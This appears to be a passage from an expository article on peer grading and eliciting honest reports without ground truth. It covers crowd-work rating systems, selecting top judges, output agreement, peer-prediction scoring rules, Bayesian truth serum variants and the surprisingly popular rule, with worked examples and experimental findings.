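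Shared errors weaken this filter too. If half the variance of each grader's noise is shared by everyone who reads the essay, the multiplier for three graders falls from 0.75 to 0.6, and adding more graders cannot raise it above 0.67. If the graders are themselves competing for the k places, each may also gain by marking down a rival. Impartial rules address this problem.

Rankings of people regress in the same way. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists whose forecasts the *Wall Street Journal* published for the second half of 2005. His forecasts for the next half-year ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

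### Filters on crowd-work platforms

The crowd guild, which Whiting and colleagues tested on Mechanical Turk workers, filters workers by assigning them public levels. The platform randomly picked about one in ten of a worker's submissions and sent each to a reviewer one level higher. The reviewer judged whether the work was below the worker's level, at that level, or good enough for one or two levels up. The platform averaged these ratings over a window of ten reviews and changed the worker's level when the average crossed a threshold. It demoted workers only if they received the lowest rating in about nine out of ten reviews. Higher levels came with higher recommended pay.

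After two weeks, 151 workers were at Level 1, 30 at Level 2, 13 at Level 3 and two at Level 4. Peer ratings predicted workers' accuracy on the planted test tasks, but their acceptance rates on Mechanical Turk did not. A model that combined peer ratings, acceptance rates and four other variables explained only about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. The ratings may therefore be useful for choosing a large group of workers, but they are weak evidence about any one worker. The researchers tested the average ratings, not the levels themselves, and two workers at Level 4 are too few to show whether the highest level holds the best workers.

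The acceptance rates were uninformative partly because nearly every worker's rate is high. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2019) note in *Boomerang* that rates on Mechanical Turk are often above 97 percent regardless of the quality of the work. Many requesters accept even terrible work to avoid complaints. The paper presents a rating system, also called Boomerang, in which ratings affect the person who gave them. If a requester rates a worker highly, that worker gets early access to the requester's next tasks, so a requester who rates poor work generously is likely to get the same worker again. Workers also rate requesters, and those ratings set the order of tasks in the worker's list.

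To test Boomerang, the researchers randomly assigned 35 requesters to use either Boomerang or an ordinary rating form. The requesters rated workers on three tasks and then made ten private choices, each time picking the best of three workers. Boomerang ratings correctly predicted an average of 4.6 of the ten choices, compared with 3.9 for ordinary ratings and 3.3 for guessing. Each requester gave 21 ratings, of which an average of 8.7 were top ratings with Boomerang and 15.2 with the ordinary form. In a similar experiment, 42 workers rated requesters, and the average number of correct predictions was 5.6 with Boomerang and 4.5 with the ordinary form.

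These experiments show that people rated more candidly, but a candid rating can still be mistaken. In one further experiment, twelve requesters accepted or rejected answers that the researchers had already marked as correct or incorrect. Those who knew that workers would see their rejection rates made the right decision 78 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the others. With so few people, the difference was only just statistically significant.

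Boomerang also depends on requesters and workers meeting again. Gaikwad and colleagues acknowledge that a requester with only one task to post may see little point in rating carefully. A peer grader who marks a stranger's essay once may have as little reason to take care.

### A few selected judges or the whole crowd

Dropping weak graders reduces error, but dropping too many loses the benefit of averaging. Mannes and colleagues tested this trade-off on about 31,700 numerical estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. They ranked people by past accuracy and compared the top-ranked person, the average of the top few, and the average of everybody. The average of the top three to six almost always beat the top-ranked person and did at least as well as the average of everybody. The first three to five judges provide most of the benefit of averaging, and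 choosing several is safer than relying on one person who may have been lucky.

The best group size can be much larger when the crowd is huge. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) studied fantasy football, in which people pick real players and earn points from their performance. Each week, every participant names a captain, whose points count double. The study used earlier seasons to rank 61,635 participants, then calculated what a crowd's most popular captain would have earned over the next season. Copying a random participant earned 212 points on average, and following the whole crowd earned about 280. Following the top-ranked participants earned more than 300 for every group size up to 10,000, although 93 percent of those 10,000 people earned less than that with their own choices.

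Goldstein and colleagues explain this with a model of a vote between two options. The best judge is right 80 percent of the time, the 60th best 59 percent, and the 100th best 54.5 percent. Every judge is better than chance, but the majority is most accurate when only the best 61 vote. Lower-ranked judges add more noise than information, and with thousands of voters, the majority is less accurate than the best judge alone.

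Selecting for skill can also produce a group whose members make the same mistakes. In *Who Should Be the Captain This Week?*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied the same captain choices but used social media data to assemble diverse crowds. These crowds beat crowds of the top 10 or 20 percent of past performers.

Some studies find that the best individual beats the crowd. In *Crowd IQ* (2024), which pooled people's answers to an intelligence test, the smartest member outscored large crowds of very mixed ability, but crowds of similar ability greatly outscored their smartest member. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* describes the same pattern among people who read medical images. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had people and language models predict which new ventures would succeed, and no combination of them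 beat the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But identifying the best evaluator required the ventures' results, and a requester without ground truth never gets such results.

She has no record of past accuracy to select graders by, either. Wang and colleagues replaced that record with peer-prediction scores, which compare each person's forecasts with other people's. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top 10 percent of people by peer score, or of the top ten people if that was more. Across the 14 datasets, this was significantly and consistently more accurate than four existing methods that also don't need known outcomes, including the plain average. Five different scoring formulas worked about equally well. In the smallest datasets, which had 20 forecasters, the top ten were half the group, so much of the benefit there may have come from dropping the worst forecasters.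 *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) similarly finds that simple weights based on past agreement can be enough for crowds of language models, if the models' errors are only weakly correlated.

Wang and colleagues assumed that people report their beliefs truthfully. They also scored forecasts from earlier projects, whose participants had no reason to try to raise their peer scores, whereas graders who know that their pay depends on such a filter have an incentive to do so.

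### Learning to guess the majority

Requesters on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for finished work, and workers cannot contest the decision. Gaikwad and colleagues gave 40 workers a list of tasks from requesters with randomly assigned rejection rates. Of the 180 tasks the workers completed, 75 percent came from requesters who rejected no more than 3 percent of submissions. Workers this careful to avoid rejection will probably also notice which reports get rejected. If the rejected reports are the ones that disagree with the majority, workers have a reason to predict the majority's verdict instead of judging the essay.

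In the earlier example of two graders and one item, a bonus for matching gave a grader who saw "low" a reason to report "high". With the same numbers, she has the same reason if the requester pays her only for matching the majority of three other graders, who all report honestly.

The grader would do even better if she stopped reading the essays. Over many essays, an honest grader matches the majority 66 percent of the time, while one who always reports "high" without reading matches it 68 percent. If the other graders do the same, the majority will approve every essay, and the requester will pay every grader and keep all the bad work. The graders will also agree on every essay, so estimating their accuracy from agreement would give each of them 100 percent.

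## Paying for agreement, and the original peer-prediction payment

The simplest way to pay graders without an answer key is to give two of them the same item and pay both a bonus if their reports match. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) calls this rule *output agreement*. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same image, type words without communicating, and score points when both type the same word. Players have labelled more than a hundred million images this way.

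In the running example, a grader who sees "low" is more likely to earn this bonus by lying. Her report matches an honest partner's 54 percent of the time if she reports "high" and 46 percent of the time if she reports "low".

A bonus for matching does reward honesty in some settings. If graders in that example saw "high" for only 15 percent of bad items instead of 45 percent, a grader who saw "low" would put the probability that the other grader also saw "low" at 0.745. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call beliefs *self-dominating* when a grader considers her own observation, whatever it is, the most likely one for anybody else. Truth-telling is then an equilibrium under output agreement. This condition holds for two people who count the customers in the same restaurant at the same moment. It does not hold for a customer who has a bad experience with a popular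 product, because she may think she was unlucky and most other customers are satisfied.

### What a bonus for matching elicits

Waggoner and Chen show that output agreement elicits *common knowledge*, meaning what all the graders know, know that the others know, and so on without end. In one strict equilibrium, graders give the best answer that common knowledge supports and leave out what they know privately. This helps explain the ESP Game's success, since two strangers looking at a picture of a dog can each be sure that the other sees a dog. In the running example, neither grader's impression is common knowledge. Their only common knowledge is that most items look high, so in this equilibrium both report "high" every time.

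Graders who try to predict each other's answers may agree on one that both know is wrong. Waggoner and Chen give an example in which two players earn a point for naming the same shape, which is a star with probability 0.40 and a triangle with probability 0.60. Ann always sees the shape. Ben sees it clearly in only 25 percent of cases, all of them triangles. In the other 75 percent, he thinks a star is slightly more likely (0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53), so if he is honest, he says "star". When Ann sees a triangle, the probability that Ben also knows it is a triangle is only 0.25 / 0.60 = 0.42, so she does better to say "star" as well. Once Ann always says "star", so does Ben, even when both can see a triangle.

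This problem doesn't arise when graders estimate a numerical average. If they lose money according to the squared distance between their reports, the same back-and-forth reasoning leads them to the mean that common knowledge implies.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for every group of graders unless the rule depends on what the graders know. Suppose one grader can tell a sound proof from a flawed one and the others cannot. The others' reports follow the same pattern for both kinds of proof, so comparing the expert's report with theirs cannot give the expert a strict reason to report the difference. The few Hamburg students who noticed an error their classmates had missed were in much the same position.

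### Paying for a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser based their payment on a *scoring rule*, which pays a forecaster based on the probabilities she states and the actual outcome. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if she maximizes her expected payment only by stating what she believes.

Paying her the probability she gave to the actual outcome is not a proper scoring rule. If she thinks the chance of rain is 0.54 and says so, she earns 0.54 × 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.50 on average. If she claims to be certain of rain, she earns 0.54 on average.

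Two rules avoid this, where q is the probability that she gave to the outcome that occurred:

- The *logarithmic rule* pays ln q.
- The *quadratic rule* pays 2q minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she stated.

To see why the quadratic rule works, write pᵢ for her true probability of outcome i and qᵢ for the one she states. Her expected payment is

2 Σ pᵢqᵢ − Σ qᵢ² = Σ pᵢ² − Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

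Her statement affects only the last sum, which is zero when she is honest and positive otherwise. For the logarithmic rule with two outcomes, the expected payment is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q < p and negative when q > p, so the expected payment is highest at q = p.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Graders would find it tedious to state probabilities for one another's reports. In the method of Miller and colleagues, they report only what they saw, and the organiser works out the forecast:

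1. She picks a reference grader for each grader, someone else who judged the same item.
2. The grader reports "high" or "low".
3. The organiser uses Bayes' rule to calculate what a person who saw that signal should expect of the reference grader. A report of "high" becomes a forecast of 71 percent "high" and 29 percent "low". A report of "low" becomes a forecast of 54 percent "high" and 46 percent "low".
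4. She scores this forecast against the reference grader's actual report.

With the logarithmic rule, the scores are:

| | Reference grader reports high | Reference grader reports low |
|---|---|---|
| Grader reports high | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Grader reports low | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

A grader who has seen "low" expects 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69 if she tells the truth. If she reports "high", she expects 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75. After seeing "high", she expects −0.60 from honesty and −0.66 from lying.

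Under the payments in the table, a grader does best to report "high" only if they think the reference grader will report "high" with probability above about 0.63. A plain bonus for matching puts this cut-off at 0.5. Graders who have seen "low" put the probability at 0.54 and those who have seen "high" put it at 0.71, so with the plain bonus both do best to report "high". The scoring rule moves the cut-off between the two beliefs, so each grader does best to report what they saw.

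The general proof starts from the assumption that the reference grader is honest. A grader who has seen signal s then has a belief about what the reference grader will report, and if she reports s, the organiser scores exactly that belief as her forecast. If every other report would lead to a different forecast, strict propriety means that every lie has a lower expected score. The same argument applies to every grader, so truth-telling is a strict equilibrium.

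The proof needs different signals to produce different forecasts, a condition called *stochastic relevance*. It fails if graders see "high" equally often for good and bad items, because what one grader sees is then no guide to what another will report. Miller and colleagues show that when the types of item look different to graders, the condition fails only by numerical coincidence. Near-failures are more of a practical problem, because lying barely reduces a grader's expected payment when the forecasts are close together. Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, point out that forecasts converge as reports about a product accumulate. Once everybody is nearly sure of the product's quality, a buyer's own experience hardly changes what they expect the next buyer to report, and the payments needed for honesty rise. They suggest that the organiser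 stop collecting reports at that stage.

### Covering the cost of effort

A grader who doesn't read the item expects the reference grader to report "high" with probability 0.65. This is just above the cut-off, so her best report is "high", which earns an average score of −0.656. A grader who reads and reports honestly averages −0.632. The difference is 0.024, so if she values the effort of reading at ten cents, the organiser must multiply all scores by slightly more than four. This scaling doesn't change which report is best. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier always exists when stochastic relevance holds, provided the other graders also read and report honestly.

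Logarithmic scores are never positive, so graders would owe the organiser money. To prevent this, she can add a constant to every payment, which again leaves the best report unchanged. With a multiplier of 4.15, adding $5.16 raises the lowest payment to zero. The organiser then pays an average of $2.54 per report to motivate $0.10 worth of reading.

Jurca and Faltings look for cheaper payments by *linear programming*, a standard method for minimising a cost subject to constraints. The constraints are that no payment is negative and that honesty beats each alternative by a chosen margin. In their example, customers review a plumber. The cheapest honest-making payments cost 7 percent of the price of the plumber's work per review, while payments from scoring rules cost 17 to 22 percent. The same approach, applied to the running example, gives these amounts:

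| | Logarithmic rule | Cheapest payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both report high | $3.75 | $0.88 |
| Both report low | $1.98 | $1.63 |
| Grader reports high, reference grader low | $0 | $0 |
| Grader reports low, reference grader high | $2.57 | $0 |
| Average for reading and reporting honestly | $2.54 | $0.67 |
| Average for reporting "high" without reading | $2.44 | $0.57 |

The cheapest scheme is output agreement with unequal bonuses. Agreement on "low" earns nearly twice as much as agreement on "high" because it is rarer. Both schemes still pay most of the money to graders who never read the work.

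Using more reference graders lowers the cost further. In the plumber example, it falls from 7 percent of the price to 5.5 percent with two reference reports and 5.2 percent with three. Discarding suspicious reports lowers the cost more, because people gain less from submitting a false report that will probably never appear. A filter that drops useful reports at most 2 percent of the time cuts the cost to 2 percent.

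An organiser with no budget can make the graders pay each other. Miller and colleagues subtract another grader's score from each grader's payment, choosing someone whose score doesn't depend on the first grader's report. This requires at least three graders. The payments then sum to zero, but some graders will lose money and may refuse to pay, so the organiser may need to collect deposits.

### Risk, taste and outside interests

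So far we have assumed that graders care only about average earnings. Under the logarithmic rule, reporting "high" is a gamble between $3.75 and nothing, while reporting "low" pays either $2.57 or $1.98. Suppose a grader values money by its square root, so that four dollars is worth only twice as much to her as one. After seeing "high", she values the honest gamble at about 1.4 and the safer lie at about 1.5, so she lies. She would stay honest under the cheapest payments, but a grader with a different attitude to risk might not.

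Miller and colleagues offer several remedies. If the organiser knows how a grader values money, she can adjust the payments to compensate. If she doesn't, she can pay in lottery tickets, so that a higher score gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. A grader who wants to maximise her chance of winning then behaves as if she were indifferent to risk. Experiments suggest that this works fairly well when people understand the procedure. Averaging the scores from several reference graders also reduces the risk, but cannot remove the uncertainty about the item itself.

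Differences in taste cause another problem. A fan of action films may expect most people to dislike a romantic comedy that comedy fans will enjoy. If the organiser treats all graders as alike, she will calculate the wrong forecast from their reports. Miller and colleagues propose estimating separate probabilities for each type of grader and using both graders' types when scoring one against the other. This requires enough past ratings to identify the types.

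A grader may also know something about the reference grader that the report cannot express. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a grant panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the organiser asks only for the economist's own opinion, she may distort it to better predict theirs. Miller and colleagues suggest asking her to rate the proposal separately from each discipline's point of view. More generally, the organiser should ask about enough aspects of the item that nothing else a grader notices would help predict another grader's report. This is hard to do for an essay because readers can notice so many features of it.

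The main remedy for conflicts of interest is again the multiplier. In the running example, lying after a "low" loses the grader about 0.07 points before scaling. If a false "high" would earn the grader a dollar from someone else, the organiser needs a multiplier of about 15, and the payments for a single report can then differ by $13. Miller and colleagues warn that a multiplier chosen for this purpose may also lead graders to work harder than the organiser wants. They recommend choosing reviewers at random, keeping reports anonymous and excluding people with an obvious interest.

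### When beliefs differ

The organiser must also know the probabilities behind the forecasts. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings. The organiser could sort products into nine groups, from those that 10 percent of users rated "high" to those that 90 percent did, and count how many products fall into each group. But a new kind of work has no past ratings, and past ratings are useful only if the earlier graders were honest.

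Even when the records are good, a grader may disagree with the organiser about what share of items are good. Suppose the organiser thinks half the items are good and pays by the logarithmic rule, but a grader thinks 80 percent are good. After seeing "low", she still puts the probability that the reference grader will report "high" above the 0.63 cut-off, so she reports "high" herself. In this example, honesty remains best for any grader who thinks that between 29 and 74 percent of items are good.

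The margin for error can be much smaller. *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, by Jurca and Faltings, gives an example in which the organiser believes that a product is good with probability 0.80 and a buyer believes 0.82. The buyer has a bad experience and would gain 0.05 from falsely posting a positive review, with the product's price set at 1. She expects 0.087 from lying and 0.082 from honesty. Such a small difference in beliefs matters because the organiser chose the cheapest possible payments, which leave almost no margin for error.

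Jurca and Faltings then search for the cheapest payments that keep honest reporting the best strategy over a range of beliefs. In 2,000 randomly generated problems, allowing beliefs about the probability of each product type to differ by up to 0.1 raised the average cost about tenfold.

Miller and colleagues had suggested letting graders declare their prior beliefs along with their reports. Jurca and Faltings show that a grader with an outside interest can exploit this. In their example, the buyer with the bad experience can claim that she had expected only a 0.11 probability of the product being good, then report a good experience. The organiser adjusts the payments to the false belief, and the buyer's expected gain is 0.176, twice what she would get by reporting both her belief and her experience honestly. Having buyers declare their beliefs before trying the product prevents this, but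 the organiser must then reach every buyer before the purchase. Later methods that need no common prior also ask graders for predictions.

### Payments that need less information

With the *peer truth serum* of Faltings and colleagues, graders submit only a report, and the organiser doesn't need to know how they update their beliefs. The mechanism pays nothing for a mismatch, and for a match it pays a constant divided by the share of past reports that gave the same answer. If 65 percent of past reports are "high" and the constant is one dollar, a match on "high" pays 1 / 0.65 = $1.54 and a match on "low" pays 1 / 0.35 = $2.86. A grader who hasn't looked at the work expects one dollar from either report. A grader who has seen "low" expects $1.33 from reporting "low" and $0.82 from reporting "high". These bonuses are in the same proportion as the cheapest payments in the earlier table.

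Honesty is best under this rule if seeing an answer raises the probability that another grader will report it by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other report. With two possible answers, this holds whenever seeing an answer makes a grader think others are more likely to have seen it too. It can fail with three or more answers. Suppose seeing a B raises a grader's probability that another grader will report B from 0.60 to 0.70, and her probability of an A report from 0.05 to 0.08. The factors are 1.17 and 1.6, so she earns more on average by reporting A.

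The record of past reports may also be misleading at first. If it starts at half "high" and half "low", the two bonuses are equal, so graders who see "low" report "high", as they do under output agreement. These false reports raise the recorded share of "high". Once it passes 54 percent, honest reporting becomes graders' best strategy, and the share then moves towards its true value of 65 percent. Faltings and colleagues prove that the record converges on the truth if graders share a belief that lies on the same side of the published figures as the truth. They also tested the payment on Swissnoise, a website for predicting public events, by randomly assigning users to it or to a conventional prediction market. The two produced about equally accurate forecasts, although only the market required knowing the outcomes.

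All these payments still allow graders to coordinate on an uninformative report. In another plumber example, from *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014; first published in 2009), customers earn $1.54 for agreeing that the service was good and $2.62 for agreeing that it was bad. Honest customers average about $1.40, but if everyone always complains, each earns $2.62. With at least four customers, the organiser can compare each report with all the others and pay most when all but one of the others agree with it. She also pays a small amount to a lone dissenter. Honesty is then the only equilibrium in which everybody follows the same fixed rule for turning observations into reports, though groups whose members follow different rules may still be able to collude.

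When graders give only a report, any payment is limited in what it can achieve. With two possible reports and one reference grader, the payments can only set a cut-off between beliefs. With more possible reports, they divide the set of possible beliefs into regions with straight boundaries, a pattern called a *power diagram*. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) describes a result by Frongillo and Witkowski that a truthful equilibrium is possible only if the beliefs that could follow each signal fit inside a separate region.

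This condition can fail when graders have different priors. In the running example, suppose one grader thinks 75 percent of items are good and sees "low", while another thinks 30 percent are good and sees "high". Both then believe that the reference grader will report "high" with probability 0.63. Any payment based only on their reports and the reference grader's gives them the same incentives, so it cannot make honesty strictly best for both.

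## Asking graders to predict what others will say

In the original peer-prediction method, the organiser turns each report into a forecast, so she has to know the graders' probabilities. In 2004 Prelec proposed asking the graders for the forecast instead. Under his *Bayesian truth serum*, each grader answers the question ("high" or "low") and estimates what share of the other graders will give each answer. The graders must still have a common prior, but the organiser no longer needs to know it.

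She gives every grader two scores. The *information score* depends on the grader's answer:

information score = ln (actual share of graders giving that answer / average forecast of that share)

The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n forecasts. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than the graders collectively predicted. To calculate a grader's *prediction score*, the organiser multiplies each answer's actual share by ln (her forecast share / actual share) and adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores zero and any other scores less, so this is a strictly proper scoring rule. In a very large group, one person's answer barely changes the shares, so a grader can choose her answer and her forecast separately.

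### The truth serum in the running example

Suppose a very large group judges one item and everybody is honest. Graders who saw "high" forecast that 71 percent of the others will report "high", and those who saw "low" forecast that 54 percent will.

| | Item is good | Item is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Graders reporting "high" | 85% | 45% |
| Average forecast of "high" | 68% | 61% |
| Information score for "high" | 0.22 | −0.30 |
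| Graders reporting "low" | 15% | 55% |
| Average forecast of "low" | 31% | 37% |
| Information score for "low" | −0.73 | 0.38 |

A grader who saw "low" thinks the item is good with probability 0.21. She therefore expects 0.21 × (−0.73) + 0.79 × 0.38 = 0.15 from reporting "low", and 0.21 × 0.22 + 0.79 × (−0.30) = −0.19 from reporting "high". A grader who saw "high" expects 0.04 from reporting honestly and −0.34 from lying.

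The grader who saw "low" still thinks that any other grader is slightly more likely to report "high" than "low", which is why a bonus for matching led her to lie. But she also expects the group to underestimate how common "low" is, because her own observation is evidence that it is common and the graders who saw "high" don't have that evidence. She expects 46 percent of the group to report "low" but the average forecast to be only about 36 percent, because the graders who saw "high" will forecast just 29 percent. Likewise, a grader in the majority, who saw "high", expects 71 percent to report it and the average forecast to be about 66 percent. Everyone expects their own answer to be more common than predicted, so a grader who expects to be outnumbered has no reason to hide her view.

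If the organiser gives the two scores equal weight, they always add up to zero across the group, so she can run the scheme without a budget or add a flat fee. But the group as a whole then earns no more from honest reading than from any other behaviour. Lehmann notes that the truth serum has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as much as the truthful one.

### Small groups and different priors

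Prelec's guarantee holds only for large enough groups, and the size needed depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) show in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* that the guarantee can fail with three graders. The version of Prelec's method for finite groups adds one imaginary "high" and one imaginary "low" to the count, to avoid shares of zero. It also compares each grader with one other grader at a time and leaves both of them out of the count. With three graders, that leaves one real report and two imaginary ones, so the share of "high" is always a third or two thirds.

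In the running example, graders who saw "high" forecast a share of 71 percent, which is more than it can ever be. "High" therefore tends to look less common than predicted. A grader who saw it expects an information score of −0.18 for reporting honestly and 0.21 for lying. Another practical defect of the original score is that a grader who forecasts zero percent for an answer receives minus infinity if anybody gives that answer.

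The robust version collects the same two reports but scores them differently, using two other graders:

1. The organiser takes the reference grader's forecast of the share of "high" reports.
2. She raises it if the grader being scored reported "high" and lowers it if that grader reported "low". The size of the shift is the forecast's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
3. She scores the shifted forecast against a third grader's report, using the quadratic rule on a scale from 0 to 1.
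4. She adds a quadratic score for the grader's own forecast of that same report.

Suppose the reference grader saw "high" and forecasts 71 percent. The organiser shifts this to 100 percent if the grader reports "high", or to 42 percent if she reports "low". If the grader knew what the reference grader had seen, she would think the third grader saw "high" with probability 76 percent after seeing "high" herself, and 59 percent after seeing "low". Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss is the square of the distance between belief and forecast, so she prefers the shifted forecast closer to her belief, which is 100 percent if she saw "high" and 42 percent if she saw "low".

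The grader's own observation would move the reference grader's forecast up or down, so that forecast always lies between the grader's two possible beliefs. An honest report moves the forecast in the same direction as her observation would. A grader who saw "low" expects to score 0.66 if she is honest and 0.54 if she lies, averaged over what the reference grader might have seen. Witkowski and Parkes prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium for any group of three or more graders with a common prior. Every total score lies between 0 and 2, so no grader owes money. The method works only for questions with two answers. Researchers later used it in a field trial among entrepreneurs in India.

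Graders with different priors need another method. In the earlier example, two graders with different priors saw opposite signals but made the same forecast, a 0.63 probability that the reference grader would report "high". Seeing "low" had lowered one grader's forecast from 0.75, while seeing "high" had raised the other's from 0.57.

Witkowski and Parkes use this change in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*. The organiser asks for one forecast before the grader sees the item and another afterwards, and reads a rise as "high" and a fall as "low". The organiser then scores both forecasts against the "high" or "low" inferred from another grader's forecasts. In their example, someone who has bought a camera online forecasts a 0.59 probability that another buyer will be satisfied, then lowers it to 0.34 after being disappointed with the pictures. Her two quadratic scores total 1.40 if the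 other buyer was satisfied and 1.54 if not. (The paper mistakenly gives 1.54 for a satisfied buyer.) What the organiser infers about her own experience affects only other people's payments, so she has no reason to distort either forecast.

The organiser must ask each grader for a forecast before the grader sees the item. This is possible when a reviewer can forecast from a paper's abstract before opening the full text, but not in a poll about opinions that people already hold. In another version, the second question asks only for "high" or "low", which is easier to answer. This version requires the organiser to know a minimum amount by which seeing an item changes a grader's forecast. Both versions are again limited to two answers.

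The common prior is a significant assumption. Lehmann points out that publicly available data often show people with very different priors. Researchers could test the assumption using the answers collected for the truth serum, but he found no study that reported doing so.

### Finding the better informed

The truth serum also gives the organiser a measure of who knew more. If the item in the running example is good, honest graders who saw "high" have a total score of 0.17, and those who saw "low" have −0.95. The gap is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the item being good, 0.65 and 0.21. The total therefore ranks graders by the probability they gave to the truth, even though the organiser doesn't know it. A high score on one item may only reflect luck, since all the graders in this example are equally skilled. The organiser would need scores from many items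 to identify the better judges.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to choose answers. Their rule selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. In their example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, because they know that Philadelphia is a large and historic city, and they expect nearly everyone else to say yes too. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a very high share of "yes" votes. The actual share is lower, so the rule selects "no".

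Weighting votes by confidence can't replace asking people to forecast how others will vote. The paper describes two questions on which two thirds of people vote "yes", with "yes" voters 67 percent confident and "no" voters 83 percent confident. On the first question, "yes" voters forecast that 86 percent of people will vote "yes", and "no" voters forecast 71 percent. "Yes" gets fewer votes than either group forecast, so the answer is "no". On the second, the forecasts are 50 percent from "yes" voters and 25 percent from "no" voters. "Yes" gets more votes than either group forecast, so the answer is "yes". Because the votes and confidence are the same on both questions, a rule that uses only those can't get both right.

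The method still works only if right and wrong answers produce different patterns of reports. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, one grader in ten notices the flaw in a deceptive essay and one in ten wrongly rejects a sound one, so both essays get the same vote. If the graders' forecasts depend only on their verdicts, both essays also get the same forecasts, and the surprisingly popular rule gives both the same result. The rule can help only if the graders who notice the flaw realise that others will miss it, or if the votes differ in some other way.

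Prelec and his co-authors tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no decisions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The participants included students, crowd workers, dermatologists and art professionals. Overall, the rule made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 decisions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 36 percent fewer errors than the majority and 24 percent fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22 percent fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

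The artworks show how the rule can correct a shared bias. Expensive art is rare, so people hesitate to put a high price on an unfamiliar piece. The average professional correctly judged a $100,000 artwork to be worth more than $30,000 about 30 percent of the time, while a majority vote of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect reduced the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter.

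The choice of questions gave the rule many errors to correct. Every statement about a capital named the state's largest city, which in most states is not the capital. The researchers also selected general-knowledge questions so that the majority in a pilot had been wrong on about half of them. The rule reduced errors by 48 percent on the capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge. It rarely overturns a majority when forecasts are near 50 percent, and the general-knowledge participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, gave forecasts between 40 and 60 percent on 81 percent of questions, compared with 22 percent in the other studies.

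Later tests have been less favourable. Lehmann reports that Wilkening and colleagues replicated the original results in 2022, but that in their own study the rule did not significantly beat majority or confidence-weighted votes. A different rule, which gives more weight to people whose own prediction differs from what they expect of others, did better. In three studies by Rutchick and colleagues, the truth-serum method did no better than simpler ones, although the participants did barely better than chance and so had little knowledge to combine. Palley and Soll tested related methods and found clear gains in laboratory tasks with biased coins, but the methods reduced error by only about 1 percent in predictions of basketball games.

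### Effects on honesty and effort

The surprisingly popular rule is a way to combine answers. Whether the payments make people more honest is a separate question, and Lehmann argues that most experiments with the truth serum never tested it. Prelec had suggested that organisers could skip explaining the formula and just assure people that honesty would earn them the most. Most researchers followed this advice, so participants could respond only to the assurance, because they never saw the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to telling people they are connected to a lie detector.

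The assurance seems to work. Lehmann describes an experiment by Weaver and Prelec in which people donated 44 percent of their earnings when the donation was real. When it was hypothetical, they said they would give 77 percent, but only 47 percent if the researchers had told them that honesty paid. In an experiment by Barrage and Lee, 40 percent voted for a real donation and 81 percent for a hypothetical one, but only 66 percent voted for the hypothetical one after receiving the assurance. In an experiment by Shaw and colleagues that is closer to peer grading, laypeople who received the assurance judged the quality of content more accurately than those paid under a proper scoring rule.

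There is much less evidence about the payment itself. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They received no assurance about honesty but saw their truth-serum score after each answer, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. Lehmann considers this weak evidence that people learned from the scores. Frank and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, and paid extra for some results. The assurance reduced false reports, but adding live scores made little further difference. They gave a bonus only to the top third of scorers, as many such studies do, and Lehmann objects that this distorts the incentives. A grader who has to finish in the top third may prefer a risky answer to the one with the best average score.

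More recent experiments have tested simpler payments that people can understand. Lehmann describes the *Bayesian market*, in which people answer "yes" by buying an asset from the organiser. The asset's value is the share of people who buy it, so if 60 percent buy, it is worth 60 cents. At a price of 35 cents, someone who expects more than 35 percent to buy should buy.

In 2025 Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested a similar payment called peer betting, and explained the rewards in full without suggesting that honesty was best. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the real one, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from the real box as a clue. Those who bet on their peers did more of this work than those paid a flat fee, but less than those who bet on the actual answer. The extra clues made their judgements more accurate. In a second study, peer betting raised admissions of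 breaking infection-control guidance by 10 percent, but participants reported understanding the task less well. A separate 2025 experiment with a Bayesian market found no effect on honesty.

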